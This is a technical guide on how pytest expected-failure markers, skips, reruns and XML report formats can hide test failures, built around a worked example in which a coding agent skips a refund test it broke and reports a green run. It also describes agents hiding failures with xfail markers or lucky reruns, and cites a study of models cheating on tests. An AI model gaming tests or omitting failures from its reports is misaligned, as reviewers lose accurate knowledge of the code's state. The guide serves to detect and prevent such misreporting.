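- The setting `run=False` in the marker stops pytest from running the test at all. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests* suggests this for tests that crash Python itself.
- A call to `pytest.xfail()` inside a test ends the test at that line, even if the remaining lines would have succeeded.
- If the setup of a marked test fails, pytest counts an expected failure although the body never ran. pytest's own test suite includes this case.

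A report should note when the body of a test didn't run, because the result is then no more informative than a skip.

### Strict and non-strict marking

Pytest's xfail markers are non-strict by default, so a marked test can fail or pass without failing the run. With `strict=True`, an unexpected pass counts as a failure, and pytest exits with code 1. A project can make all its xfail markers strict with the `strict_xfail` setting. Pytest 9.0 added a general strict mode that turns this setting on, according to the changelog reprinted in Arch Linux's *chore(deps): update dependency pytest to v9*.

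Ganssle considers non-strict markers little better than a slow skip, because few people will notice a handful of unexpected passes among thousands of results.

Test programs in many languages print their results in the Test Anything Protocol (TAP), a text format with a similar marker. A line such as `not ok 14 # TODO bend space and time` reports a failed test with a TODO directive, meaning the feature or fix doesn't exist yet. Under the *TAP14* specification, a program that reads this output must not count the failure against the run. If the test starts to pass, the program may point this out, and developers should turn the test into an ordinary one.

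The table also includes unittest, Python's built-in test library, and DejaGnu, a test framework from the GNU project. The unittest entry follows the description in *Clarify expectedFailure in the unittest docs* (Smith, 2018), and GNU's release notes list DejaGnu's exit codes.

| Marking | Marked test fails | Marked test passes |
|---|---|---|
| pytest, non-strict | Green | Green |
| pytest, strict | Green | Red |
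| unittest `expectedFailure` | Green | Red |
| DejaGnu expected failure | Green | Red |
| TAP `TODO` | Green | Green, possibly with a notice |

The middle column is the same throughout. Strict marking draws attention to tests that have started to pass, but it doesn't stop an agent from marking a test as an expected failure when its own change has just broken it.

Pytest offers a partial safeguard. A developer can name the expected type of error in the marker, as in `raises=ValueError`, and pytest then counts any other type as an ordinary failure.

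### Known bugs and unwritten code

One well-established use of expected failures is to record a known bug. A good bug report contains a short example that reproduces the problem, and Ganssle suggests adding this example to the suite as a test marked as an expected failure. If the marker is strict, the run fails as soon as someone fixes the bug, even by accident. The developer then removes the marker, leaving an ordinary test that will fail if the bug returns.

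Developers can also mark tests as expected failures when they write them before the code. Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues (2015), in *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation*, describe this practice in OpenWorm, a project to build a computer model of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Without the marking, CI would reject early contributions because the code needed to pass the tests is still missing. Marking the tests lets work continue and keeps the missing features visible, and the share of tests that pass measures progress.

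Sarma and colleagues report that OpenWorm used both skips and expected failures extensively. Their example involves skips, though. The project often added checks on biological data before adding the data, and skipped those checks until the data arrived.

### How one marker hides a regression

Suppose the test the agent skipped in the 412-test example checks a refund for half of a $19.99 order. Half of 1,999 cents is 999.5, which the shop rounds to 1,000. The code returned 1,000 before the agent's change, but now it drops the fraction and returns 999, so the test correctly fails.

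Instead of skipping the test, the agent could have added this line:

```diff
+@pytest.mark.xfail(reason="rounding issue")
 def test_refund_rounding():
     assert refund_cents(1999, share=0.5) == 1000
```

The closing line of run 3 would then have been:

```
345 passed, 21 skipped, 38 deselected, 7 xfailed, 1 xpassed
```

As with the skip, the exit code is still 0 and CI will accept the result. The test's assertion hasn't changed, so a reviewer who looks only for weakened assertions will find nothing wrong. Even the reason is true, although it omits that the agent caused the issue.

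A marker can be harder to find when it isn't in the test's own file. In pytest, shared setup code can add a marker while the tests are running, so an edit to `conftest.py` can affect a test in a file the agent never touched.

The marker also applies to later failures. If another change makes `refund_cents` return 0, pytest will report the same expected failure as before. Adding `raises=AssertionError` would expose a crash that raises a different error, but not a wrong amount.

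### Whether an expected failure needs more disclosure than a skip

There is a case for asking agents to disclose more about expected failures than about skips:

1. A marked test normally runs, so its failure is evidence about the current code. A skip provides no such evidence.
2. The evidence is unfavorable. Either the program doesn't do something that a developer wanted, or the test is broken.
3. The marker keeps the failure out of the places where people usually look. The run is green, and pytest prints neither the error message nor, by default, the test's name.
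4. An expected failure contradicts a literal "all tests pass", whereas a skip by itself only leaves the claim unsupported.

An agent that leaves an expected failure out of its summary omits a known problem, whereas a skipped test might well have passed if it had run.

This seems right for markers that were in the project before the task, but less convincing for markers the agent adds, because an agent usually adds a skip after seeing the test fail. In the 412-test example, the agent had seen the refund test fail twice, so skipping it concealed as much as marking it as an expected failure would have.

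Asking for less detail about new skips than about new expected failures would also give agents a reason to prefer skips, and a skipped test can't reveal that someone has fixed the bug. Skipping a test already raises the pass rate among executed tests, which marking it as an expected failure doesn't do. An agent should therefore give the same details for both.

The main objection to listing expected failures is that most of them give readers no new information. GNU's manual for DejaGnu says that an expected failure indicates "no change in a known bug", and pytest hides the details by default to keep its output short. Large projects can have many such failures. *Empirical Derivations from an Evolving Test Suite* (Ruohonen and Tiwari, 2025) reproduces a log entry for the operating system NetBSD with 10,226 passes, 608 skips, 87 expected failures and 2 ordinary failures. NetBSD's expected failures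 range from long-standing bugs to unimplemented parts of standards. Printing all 87 names after every change would soon lead people to ignore the list.

But this argument only applies to repeating old entries. The refund test passed before the agent's change, so its failure is new information. NetBSD's log already treats ordinary failures in a similar way. The entry lists totals for each category, followed by a single new failure by name.

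A marker without `raises` accepts any error, so a test with an old entry may now be failing for a different reason. If the agent has edited the code that a marked test covers, it should check that the test still fails for the recorded reason.

### The seven marked tests in the example

An agent can list the marked tests with `-ra`, the option that also lists skips. For run 3, this part of the output might be:

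```
XFAIL tests/test_currency.py::test_convert[JPY] - no decimals, #212
XFAIL tests/test_currency.py::test_convert[KRW] - no decimals, #212
XFAIL tests/test_currency.py::test_convert[CLP] - no decimals, #212
XFAIL tests/test_export.py::test_export_pdf - not written yet, #305
XFAIL tests/test_export.py::test_export_csv - not written yet, #305
XFAIL tests/test_orders.py::test_cancel_twice
XPASS tests/test_import.py::test_semicolon_file - fails to load, #188
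```

Each of these tests has its own line and full name, whereas skips are grouped. The three currency tests cover the same bug, and the two export tests cover a feature that nobody has written yet. `test_cancel_twice` has no reason listed, so a reader can't tell which problem it is meant to cover.

To see the errors behind the entries, an agent can add `--runxfail`, which makes pytest ignore the markers. With the same code and filter, the closing line becomes:

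```
6 failed, 346 passed, 22 skipped, 38 deselected
```

The run now fails, and pytest prints the six error messages, which can reveal a test that fails for the wrong reason. Ganssle describes a function that crashes when it receives a negative number. The test for this bug mistypes the variable `v` as `w`, which is undefined, so it fails both before and after someone fixes the function. Even a strict marker would never signal the fix. Specifying `raises=ValueError` would have exposed the mistake, because an undefined variable causes a different error.

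The same problem exists in unittest. Python's *Clarify unittest expectedFailure behaviour in the documentation* warns that the `expectedFailure` marker also hides unexpected errors, so tests can become invalid without anyone noticing.

The unexpected pass needs more attention than the six failures. Suppose that `test_semicolon_file` looks like this:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(reason="fails to load, #188")
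def test_semicolon_file():
    for row in load_rows("semicolons.csv"):
        assert row.total > 0
```

When a developer added the marker, `load_rows` raised an error on semicolon-separated files. The agent may have fixed this, so that the function now returns the file's three rows and the test checks each one. Or the agent may have made `load_rows` return an empty list whenever it can't read a file, in which case the test's loop has no rows to check and the test passes. Pytest prints the same `XPASS` line in both cases.

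The DejaGnu manual, in the copy on manpagez, also requires developers to investigate both possibilities, because a change in the environment or the output can stop a test from detecting the failure. Here the agent only needs to check the rows that `load_rows` returns. If there are three and their contents are correct, it should remove the marker. If there are none, it should keep issue #188 open and make the test check the number of rows.

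A flaky test can also pass unexpectedly by chance. Some developers put non-strict markers on flaky tests so that their failures don't block the build. pytest's *Flaky tests* compares this to a manual quarantine and calls it "rather dangerous to use permanently".

With strict markers, the unexpected pass would have made run 3 fail, and the agent would have had to deal with it before reporting a passing run. This is a good reason to use them, although an agent could make the run pass again by removing the marker without checking why the test passes.

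### What to report for each marked test

Besides the identifier, reason and new-or-old status that a skip's entry has, an expected failure needs a link to the issue, if there is one, and a note of who added the marker. Unexpected passes have their own line or heading, because they require a decision about the marker. For run 3, the list could read:

```
Unexpected passes: 1
  tests/test_import.py::test_semicolon_file
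  A maintainer added the expected-failure marker for issue #188 before this change.
  load_rows now returns no rows, so the test checks nothing.
  Issue #188 is not fixed.
```

Expected failures new in this change: none

Expected failures from before this change: 6
(all markers added by maintainers)
  3  currencies without decimals, #212
  2  export not written yet, #305
  1  no reason given: tests/test_orders.py::test_cancel_twice
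```

If the agent had marked the refund test instead of skipping it, the middle part would be:

```
Expected failures new in this change: 1
  tests/test_billing.py::test_refund_rounding
  Marker added by the agent in this task. No issue yet.
  Passed on the starting commit. Now fails: assert 999 == 1000
```

With this entry in front of them, few reviewers would merge the change.

As with skips, the agent can find new entries by running the suite on the starting commit and comparing the names. It should take the names from the terminal output, because pytest's XML results file records expected failures as skips.

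An issue link is worth requiring for every new marker. DejaGnu's command for known bugs, `setup_kfail`, requires the bug's number, according to the manual on manpagez, while pytest accepts a marker with no reason. A link lets the reviewer check whether anyone knew about the bug before the agent started, though it doesn't prove that the failure is acceptable.

Knowing who added the marker matters most when one agent continues another's work. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, some tasks begin after a weaker model has cheated on tests or written a false record, and the new model must check and repair this work and tell the team about it. The average pass rate of five frontier models fell from 97% to 81% in these tasks, with individual scores ranging from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for Gemini 4 Argon. The result covers cheating in general, not expected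 failures in particular, but it is a reason not to assume that the next agent will question a marker it inherits. The project's version history may not show that an agent added the marker, since an agent often saves its changes under the name of the person who started it. The report should therefore state when an agent added the marker.

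## Keeping failed runs in the record after a green rerun

In the 412-test example, skipping the refund test at least raised the skip count by one. The closing line of run 3 doesn't show that the two flaky tests had failed, so a reader can learn about those failures only from a record of the earlier runs.

### Four events behind "it passes now"

A test that failed earlier can pass later in four ways:

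- In an automatic retry, the test runner repeats the failed test within the same run, so there is one command and one exit code.
- In a second run, the agent starts the runner again on unchanged code. Run 2 is an example. Each run has its own output and exit code.
- In a CI re-run, the CI service repeats a job on the same commit.
- In a run after an edit, the code has changed since the failure.

A passing rerun can show that someone repaired the code only if the code changed after the failure. Otherwise, the different result must come from chance or something outside the code, such as a database that is available again.

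The flake policy for Google's Fuchsia operating system defines a flake by results on exactly the same code revision. Jenkins, a widely used CI server, has a plugin that groups results by revision. According to Jenkins' *flaky test handler*, a test that both passed and failed on one revision counts as a flake, and a test that always failed counts as a failure. If the project doesn't use Git, the plugin uses the build number as the revision. A failure in build 50 and a pass in build 51 would then look like results from different code, even if the code hadn't changed.

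A green run after an edit doesn't prove that the edit fixed the problem either. Run 3 was green, but the agent's only edit between runs 2 and 3 was to add a skip marker. A flaky test can also pass by luck after an unrelated edit.

### What retries do to the odds

Suppose a test fails with probability f each time it runs on the same code, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is f^k, so the chance of at least one pass is:

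```
P(at least one pass in k runs) = 1 − f^k
```

A test that fails 70% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of passing at least once in five runs, so an agent that reruns it until it passes will usually not need long. If the agent then reports only the pass, the reader can't tell this test from one that has never failed.

The same arithmetic shows why retries are reasonable. Suppose a suite has 20 flaky tests that each fail 2% of the time, and nothing else is wrong. The first run is green with probability 0.98^20, or 67%, so a third of first runs fail for reasons unrelated to the change. If the runner retries each failed test once, a test turns the run red only by failing twice, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. All 20 tests then pass with probability 0.9996^20, or 99%.

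Retrying only the failed tests is more likely to produce a green result than running the whole suite again, because it keeps the best result for each test. Two full runs include at least one green run only 89% of the time, since a different flaky test can fail in the second run.

It also keeps the best result for a test that fails because of a real bug. Suppose the agent's change introduces a timing error that makes a 21st test fail 30% of the time. With one retry per test, the run is still green about 90% of the time, and with two retries about 97%, even though the bug is just as common as before. If the report names the retried test and includes the error message, a reviewer can see that it isn't one of the 20 tests already known to be flaky.

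Passing reruns are also weak evidence that a flaky test is fixed. If a test fails 30% of the time and the agent makes an edit that has no effect on it, the next run still has a 70% chance of passing. The probability that every run passes by chance drops below 5% only after nine runs, or after 149 runs for a test that fails 2% of the time. An agent that reports having fixed a flaky test should state how many times the test has run since the edit.

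No practical number of reruns will reliably reveal a very rare failure. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates the odds for Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers. If a test fails once in 1,000 runs on average, 1,000 reruns have a 63.2% chance of revealing at least one failure, but the chance drops to 9.5% if the test fails once in 10,000 runs. The study suggests a few reruns for each commit, more at night, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness.

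All these figures assume that runs are independent, but real reruns often aren't. If an outside server is down, an immediate retry will probably fail too. A test that fails only because an earlier test left data behind will pass every time it runs alone. Gruber and Fraser (2022), in *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers*, asked 335 software developers and testers how often they met various causes of flakiness, and leftovers from earlier tests ranked second, just behind concurrency problems.

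This matters for run 2, in which the agent ran only the three failed tests. The two passes may mean that these tests fail at random, or that they fail whenever certain other tests run first. Repeating the full command from run 1 would have been a better check because it would have included the other tests.

Automatic retries also differ in how much they carry over from the failed attempt. Playwright, a tool for testing websites in a browser, starts each retry in a new process with a new browser. The plugin pytest-rerunfailures, which adds retries to pytest, used to reuse the failed attempt's test object, so data stored there could affect the next attempt. Its *Changelog* dates the fix to August 2026. The plugin still doesn't rerun setup that several tests share.

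### How tools mark a retried test

Most of these tools retry tests only if the user asks. If a test fails and then passes on a retry, the run ends green by default, but the tools differ in how visibly they report the failure.

**Maven Surefire**, the Java runner, repeats failed tests when the user sets `rerunFailingTestsCount`. As Apache Maven's *Rerun Failing Tests* explains, it prints every attempt of a test that failed at first, then adds a count of flaky tests to its closing line:

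```
Tests run: 2, Failures: 0, Errors: 0, Skipped: 0, Flakes: 1
```

A program reading Surefire's XML results file can tell a flaky test, which failed and then passed on a rerun, from one that failed every time. A flaky test's failed attempts appear as `flakyFailure` or `flakyError`. If a test never passed, its first failure appears as an ordinary `failure` or `error`, and the later ones as `rerunFailure` or `rerunError`.

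Some programs ignore or misread records of failed attempts. Surefire's own HTML report leaves out the flaky attempts, according to Apache Maven's open request *Identify flaky tests in Surefire report*. A Jenkins plugin once skipped any test with rerun entries, so a build could succeed despite failed tests. Morato reported the problem, and the plugin's developers fixed it.

Retries have also caused errors in Surefire itself. In a bug report to Apache Maven about version 2.19.1, the XML file's header counted one failing test with five reruns as six tests. Apache Maven's *rerunFailingTestsCount incorrectly marks failed parametrized test as pass* describes a parametrized test that passed with input A and failed three times with input B. Surefire called the whole test flaky and let the build pass, although input B never passed. Both reports concern old versions, but they are a reason to check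 the counts when retries are on.

**nextest**, an alternative runner for Rust, prints the failed attempt in full and then repeats the test's name at the end. The example in nextest's *Retries and flaky tests* ends with these lines (running times removed):

```
Summary    1 test run: 1 passed (1 flaky), 25 skipped
FLAKY 2/3  nextest-tests::basic test_flaky_mod_2
```

"2/3" means the test passed on the second of three permitted attempts. The passed count includes the flaky test, so an agent that copies only "1 passed" leaves out the failure.

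Nextest's XML file also includes the failed attempts of a test that later passes, but its failure total excludes them. The sample in nextest's *JUnit support* has one test that fails three times before it passes and another that never passes. The header lists one failure, for the test that never passes.

Since nextest 0.9.131, users can set `flaky-result` to `fail`, which makes flaky tests fail the run. nextest then reports that the test passed on a certain attempt "but is configured to fail when flaky" (*retry_policy.rs*). A separate setting can still record these tests as successes in the XML file, even though the exit code indicates failure.

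Playwright has the clearest categories. Its *Retries* documentation reserves "passed" for tests that passed on the first attempt and uses "flaky" for those that needed a retry to pass. The three-test example there ends with "1 flaky" and "2 passed", so someone who copies only the passed count doesn't overstate how many tests passed the first time. According to Currents' documentation, the option `--fail-on-flaky-tests` makes the run fail if any test is flaky.

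This distinction can disappear when another product imports the results. UiPath's *playwright test result states* explains that the company's test manager records a test that passed on a retry as "Passed" and keeps the failed attempts in a separate tab.

**pytest-rerunfailures** adds a count of reruns to pytest's closing line. In the example from pytest-rerunfailures, one test fails three times and the line reads "1 failed, 2 rerun". The second number counts repeated attempts, not tests. Suppose the agent had used the option `--reruns 2` in run 1, and both flaky tests had passed on their first retry. The closing line would have been:

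```
1 failed, 345 passed, 21 skipped, 38 deselected, 6 xfailed, 1 xpassed, 4 rerun
```

The first six numbers add up to 412. A reader who also adds the four reruns, two of the refund test and one of each flaky test, will get 416.

Users have to add `-rR` to see which tests the plugin retried. Since version 16.7, from September 2026, the `-rR` list also shows each attempt and the final outcome. The retried tests' error messages were harder to get until May 2026, when version 16.3 added `--rerun-show-tracebacks`, which prints them even for tests that eventually passed. A stricter option, `--fail-on-flaky`, ends the run with exit code 7 if a test passes only on a rerun, according to pytest-rerunfailures' *Command Line Interface Options*. pytest itself doesn't use that code, so a script can detect this case without reading any output.

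Bazel, a build tool that also runs tests, retries failed tests if the user sets `--flaky_test_attempts`. A test that needed more than one attempt appears as FLAKY in the test summary (Bazel's *flag cheatsheet*), but it still contributes to a successful exit code (VirtusLab's *3.6.3 CI-Specific Flags & Exit Codes*).

A successful Bazel run with a flaky test could once end with "Build completed, 1 test FAILED". A change described in *UI* (ulfjack, 2019) replaced this with "Build completed successfully", which matches the exit code. But anyone who reads only the last line no longer learns that a test failed.

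Bazel still keeps a record of the failed attempt. Its *BEP glossary* describes a machine-readable record with a separate entry and log for every attempt. Bazel's developers are stricter in their own CI, where *add --flaky_test_attempts=3, fail the pipeline when a test is flaky* allows three attempts but fails the pipeline if any test was flaky.

**GitHub Actions**, GitHub's CI service, re-runs whole jobs instead of single tests. According to GitHub's *Re-running workflows and jobs*, a re-run uses the same commit as the original. Anyone with write access can re-run all the jobs, only the failed ones or a single job, up to 50 times within 30 days. The earlier attempts stay in a menu labeled "Latest", so a reviewer has to open the run to find them.

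The limit of 50 reruns does little to prevent a lucky pass. A job that fails 95% of the time has a 93% chance of passing at least once in 51 attempts.

| Tool | Sign that a test or job passed later | Where the first failure survives | Way to make the run fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Surefire | `Flakes: 1` | Console and XML file | `failOnFlakeCount` |
| nextest | `1 passed (1 flaky)` | Console and XML file | `flaky-result = "fail"` |
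| Playwright | `1 flaky`, apart from passes | Console | `--fail-on-flaky-tests` |
| pytest-rerunfailures | `1 rerun` | Console, on request | `--fail-on-flaky` |
| Bazel | `FLAKY` | Log of the failed attempt | A check in the CI script |
| GitHub Actions | Earlier attempts in a menu | The earlier attempt's page | Not applicable |

These marks cover only a single run or CI job. If the agent starts the runner twice, the second run's output contains no reference to the first. Even with Playwright's detailed categories, an agent could therefore get a plain "3 passed" by running the same command again.

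Automatic retries make more sense in CI than in the agent's own environment. A Bazel settings file in one of Google's repositories allows each test two attempts, with a comment that this can "paper over flaky tests". According to the comment, developers should not use the setting on their own machines, because they are more likely to fix flaky failures if they see them. The same reasoning applies to an agent, which has just edited the code and is well placed to investigate. Trunk, whose product detects flaky tests, tells its users to turn retries off altogether because they interfere with detection.

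### How developers treat reruns

Agents that rerun tests are following an established human habit. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), a study of tests for a large commercial database, describes accepting a failed test after one passing rerun as a common strategy.

In Gruber and Fraser's survey, rerunning was by far the most common response to flaky tests. It averaged 2.80 on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), and the next most common response, rerunning in a different environment, averaged 1.89. Participants also reported that people rerun failed tests without analyzing the failure, which averaged 2.08, compared with 1.86 for rerunning passing tests in case they hid a bug.

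The difference came mainly from the 102 participants who worked at BMW. Their averages were 2.54 for failures and 1.54 for passes, whereas the 233 participants recruited online showed no significant difference. Nearly all the BMW participants used CI, compared with a third of the others. Gruber and Fraser suggest that the BMW participants may have learned to distrust red results after seeing frequent flaky failures.

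This distrust has some basis. Gruber and Fraser cite Google's report that 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. But they also cite a study of Firefox in which builds with failing flaky tests received more crash reports than average, and call it dangerous to treat flaky tests purely as false alarms. A rerun is a sensible first step after a failure, as long as the failure stays on record for anyone who needs to investigate it.

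Gruber and Fraser asked participants what would help, and 153 gave usable answers. The most common wish was better visualization, with 32 answers, 14 of which asked for a history of test results. One participant wrote, "We run tests so often, I often miss the bigger picture". Another wanted to know which device or environment each test had run on. The survey predates today's coding agents, but an agent can run a suite dozens of times in one task without anyone watching, which makes the bigger picture even easier to miss.

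Newer tools provide parts of this. pytest-flakefighters' *Reporting and Logging* describes a pytest extension that saves the start time, end time and outcome of every execution of a test. It can label a failure FLAKY but still counts it as failed, so the run doesn't turn green. rstest's documentation describes a runner for pytest suites that keeps the run green but lists flaky tests separately and can show how often each has failed.

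The tests agents write may also add to the problem. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) searched test code for patterns that often cause flakiness and found an average candidate rate of 0.435 for agent-written tests, compared with 0.301 for human-written ones. The agents' tests more often relied on unpredictable values (5.2% against 3.1%) and on reading or writing files (4.4% against 3.5%). Human-written tests slightly more often waited for something to finish, another common cause of flakiness.

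These figures count suspicious code, not tests that anyone saw both pass and fail. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026) argues that test code often doesn't contain enough information to decide whether a test is flaky, and that popular benchmarks have made code-based detectors look better than they are. The candidate rates are therefore only weak evidence that agents write more flaky tests.

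*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* proposes asking instead whether a particular failure was flaky, given the environment in which it happened. Answering that requires a record of the failure and a description of the environment, both of which a run history can provide.

### Runs 1 to 3 as a run history

Each entry in a run history needs at least a code version, the command, the exit code and the counts, and it should name the tests that failed. For the 412-test example (with invented names for the two flaky tests), it could read:

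```
Run 1   code A   pytest -m "not slow"
        exit 1: 3 failed, 343 passed, 21 skipped, 38 deselected,
                6 xfailed, 1 xpassed
        failed: test_refund_rounding, test_send_queue, test_cache_expiry

Run 2   code A   pytest, with the three failed tests by name
        exit 1: 1 failed, 2 passed
        failed: test_refund_rounding

Run 3   code B   pytest -m "not slow"
        exit 0: 345 passed, 22 skipped, 38 deselected,
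                6 xfailed, 1 xpassed

Change from A to B: skip marker added to test_refund_rounding
```

Runs 1 and 2 used the same code version, so `test_send_queue` and `test_cache_expiry` are flaky, not fixed. The last line shows how run 3 became green.

The code version is the easiest field to get wrong. Agents often run tests before committing, in which case Git's latest commit is the same for all three runs. Recording that commit as the code version would make run 3 look like another rerun of the same code. The agent can avoid this by making a temporary commit before each run, or by running `git add -A` and then `git write-tree`, which prints an identifier that depends on the contents of all the project's files except those Git ignores.

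Recording the command shows how much a run covered. If the agent had left the refund test out of run 2, the result would have been "2 passed" with exit code 0. Without the command, a reader could mistake this for a green run of the whole suite.

The exit code is useful when the counts are missing, such as when the runner crashes at startup. But agents often shorten the output with a command such as `pytest | tail -5`, and the shell then normally returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even if tests failed. The agent has to preserve the runner's exit code, for instance by setting the shell's `pipefail` option.

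The entry should also include the machine or environment if the results depend on it. A test that fails on the agent's machine and passes in CI on the same commit may fail every time on a machine with little memory or a different time zone, rather than at random.

The history has to include every rerun, because "failed once, then passed" and "failed four times, then passed" suggest very different failure rates. It is better for the program that operates the agent to compile the history from its command log, because an agent that writes the history itself can forget a run or leave one out.

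CI re-runs belong in the same list, with the attempt number. GitHub provides earlier attempts through its API as well as the menu, so a script can collect them. The documentation for Bazel's own CI describes a similar practice, in which a pipeline retries failed jobs and reports them as flaky if they pass the second time.

### Failures that are part of normal work

One objection to keeping every failed run is that failures are a normal part of programming. An agent that writes a test before the code expects the test to fail at first. It may then run the suite 30 times in an hour and have 22 runs fail, each of which helps it find a mistake. If the pull request listed all 22, reviewers would soon stop reading the list, and agents might run tests less often to keep their records clean.

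Most of these failures happen during editing, and a reviewer learns little about the result from them. Failures on the final code, the version the agent submits, matter more because the reviewer is about to merge it. If the final code failed once and then passed, it may fail again in CI or for users.

The code versions in the history can separate the two, but sorting by version alone leaves a loophole. In the example, both red runs used version A and the final code is B, so a strict rule would file all the failures under editing just because the agent added a skip marker afterward. Any small edit, such as a new comment, would have the same effect.

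It is safer to go through the tests that failed and look at what happened to each one after its last failure:

- If the agent edited the relevant code and the test then passed, the failure was probably part of normal work. The report can cover all such tests in one line.
- If the test passed without a relevant edit, it is flaky. The report should name it, with the error message and the numbers of passes and failures.
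- If the test never passed again, because it still fails or because the agent skipped, deselected or deleted it, the failure is unresolved and belongs at the top.

Deciding whether an edit was relevant takes judgment. If an agent changes the email code and `test_send_queue` then passes, the edit may have fixed the test, or the test may have passed by luck. If a test has both passed and failed on the same code, a single pass after an edit shouldn't move it out of the flaky group.

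For the 412-test example, the pull request could contain:

```
Final code (B): 1 run, exit 0, 345 of 412 tests passed

Unresolved: 1
  test_refund_rounding   failed in runs 1 and 2, then skipped

Flaky: 2
  test_send_queue        failed in run 1, passed in runs 2 and 3
  test_cache_expiry      failed in run 1, passed in runs 2 and 3

Failures fixed during editing: none
```

The error messages and the full history can go into an attached file. In the task with 22 red runs, the last line might instead read "Failures fixed during editing: 14 tests, in 22 runs", and the report would be no longer than this one. Since failed runs don't lengthen the report, they give agents no reason to avoid running tests while they work.

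Comparing code versions also shows when the final code is untested. Agents sometimes tidy up the code after their last test run, for example by renaming a variable or removing a line that looks unused. If the last green run tested version B and the pull request contains version C, the report should list zero runs on the final code, and the agent should run the suite again.

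## What the common report file formats record and leave out

CI services and other programs usually read test results from a file that the runner saves, not from its terminal output. Most of these files have fewer categories than pytest's closing line. JUnit XML, which many runners can write, records run 3 of the 412-test example as 374 tests with 28 skips.

### JUnit XML

The JUnit XML format is named after a Java test framework, but pytest, Vitest and Bun can write it too. The *JUnit Tests Report Reference* from cocotb, a Python tool for testing chip designs, describes its structure. A `testsuites` element contains one or more `testsuite` elements, which contain a `testcase` element for each reported test. A `failure`, `error` or `skipped` element inside the `testcase` gives the test's result. If there is none, the test passed.

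The opening tag of each `testsuite` gives the number of tests, failures, errors and skips. It has no count of passes, so the reader has to subtract the other three counts from the number of tests.

pytest writes this file if the user adds an option such as `--junitxml=results.xml`. For run 3, the file would look like this, shortened to four of its tests:

```xml
<testsuites name="pytest tests">
  <testsuite name="pytest" errors="0" failures="0" skipped="28" tests="374"
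             timestamp="2026-11-30T14:05:12+00:00">
    <testcase classname="tests.test_billing" name="test_refund_rounding">
      <skipped type="pytest.skip" message="unconditional skip">
        /app/tests/test_billing.py:57: unconditional skip</skipped>
    </testcase>
    <testcase classname="tests.test_export" name="test_export_pdf">
      <skipped type="pytest.xfail" message="not written yet, #305"/>
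    </testcase>
    <testcase classname="tests.test_import" name="test_semicolon_file"/>
    <testcase classname="tests.test_currency" name="test_convert[EUR]"/>
  </testsuite>
</testsuites>
```

In pytest's source code, the part that writes the XML has no function for deselected tests, so they get neither an entry nor a count. The total of 374 is the sum of passes, failures, skips and errors, with a correction for tests that would otherwise be counted twice.

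pytest records an expected failure as a `skipped` element with the type `pytest.xfail`. The header's count of 28 therefore includes both the 22 skips and the 6 expected failures, and a program has to read each element's type to separate them.

An unexpected pass under a non-strict marker becomes an ordinary pass. In the sample, `test_semicolon_file` looks exactly like `test_convert[EUR]`, which has no marker. The source contains the message "xfail-marked test passes unexpectedly", but only in the function that handles failures, and pytest treats a non-strict unexpected pass as a pass. Under a strict marker, the same test would get a `failure` element.

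Of the 67 tests that did not plainly pass in run 3, the file identifies 28 (22 skips and 6 expected failures). It records the unexpected pass in the same way as the 345 ordinary passes and omits the 38 deselected tests. The pass rate calculated from the header is therefore 346 of 374, or 92.5%, instead of 345 of 412, or 83.7%.

For skips, the file is more useful than the terminal's folded list because each skipped test has its own entry, so the refund test appears by name. By default, the entries don't have separate attributes for each test's file and line number, but the setting `junit_family=xunit1` adds them.

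### When the totals in the file mislead

The test count in the header can be too high. If a test fails and its teardown then causes an error, pytest writes two `testcase` elements and counts two tests. If the test passes before the teardown error, pytest writes one element and counts one test. A file that skips itself during collection also adds one test and one skip to the totals.

If a run stops early, the reported total is too low. In the earlier example with `-x`, pytest stopped after 1 failure, 120 passes and 8 skips. The XML header would give a total of 129, which leaves out the 245 tests that the run didn't reach.

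Pytest writes its XML report only at the end of the run. If the operating system kills pytest partway through, for example because the machine has run out of memory, any file from an earlier run stays in place. An agent that then reads `results.xml` will get complete and plausible counts from the wrong run. The simplest way to notice this is to check the `timestamp` attribute, which gives the time the run started.

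When a run does finish, it overwrites any earlier file with the same name. If all three runs in the example wrote to `results.xml`, the reports from the two failed runs would be lost. Using a different file name for each run, such as `run-1.xml`, avoids both problems.

Projects can add some of the missing information themselves. pytest lets test code attach named properties to the whole suite, and a few lines of shared setup code can use this to record the code version and the deselected tests:

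```python
# conftest.py
import os
import pytest

deselected = []

def pytest_deselected(items):
    deselected.extend(item.nodeid for item in items)

@pytest.fixture(scope="session", autouse=True)
def add_run_details(record_testsuite_property):
    record_testsuite_property(
        "code_version", os.environ.get("CODE_VERSION", "unknown"))
    record_testsuite_property("deselected", ", ".join(deselected))
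```

With this code, the file for run 3 would identify 66 of the 67 tests, all except the unexpected pass. But the setup code never runs if every test is deselected, and suite properties don't work with pytest-xdist, a plugin that runs tests in parallel. Programs that display JUnit XML may also ignore properties they don't recognize.

### Skipped tests in Qt's older format

Some versions of the JUnit XML format had no category for skipped tests. According to a bug report for Qt, an application framework, the XML output of its test library in version 5.0.0 seemed to follow an old JUnit schema without skips. Qt therefore put skipped tests in XML comments and in `system-err`, an element meant for a test's error output.

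A person who opened the file could still find the skips in the comments, but programs that read XML usually ignore those. According to the bug report, "it will look like some tests weren't run", and a test with several rows of input data got a single result instead of one per row, so a reader couldn't tell which inputs had passed.

The report recommends newer schemas that include a skipped status, which would have solved Qt's problem. pytest now has a similar problem with expected failures and unexpected passes. Its XML has no element for either, so pytest records them under the nearest available category. The type attribute distinguishes expected failures from other tests in that category, but unexpected passes have no such marker.

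### Three alternatives

The **Common Test Report Format (CTRF)** is a JSON format meant to be the same for every runner. pkg.go.dev's *go-ctrf* (2024) documents an early implementation for the Go language. In that version, a report contains the name of the tool, a summary, a list of tests and optional details about the environment. Part of run 3 could look like this:

```json
{"results": {
  "tool": {"name": "pytest"},
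  "summary": {"tests": 374, "passed": 346, "failed": 0,
              "pending": 0, "skipped": 22, "other": 6},
  "tests": [
    {"name": "test_refund_rounding", "status": "skipped",
     "message": "unconditional skip"},
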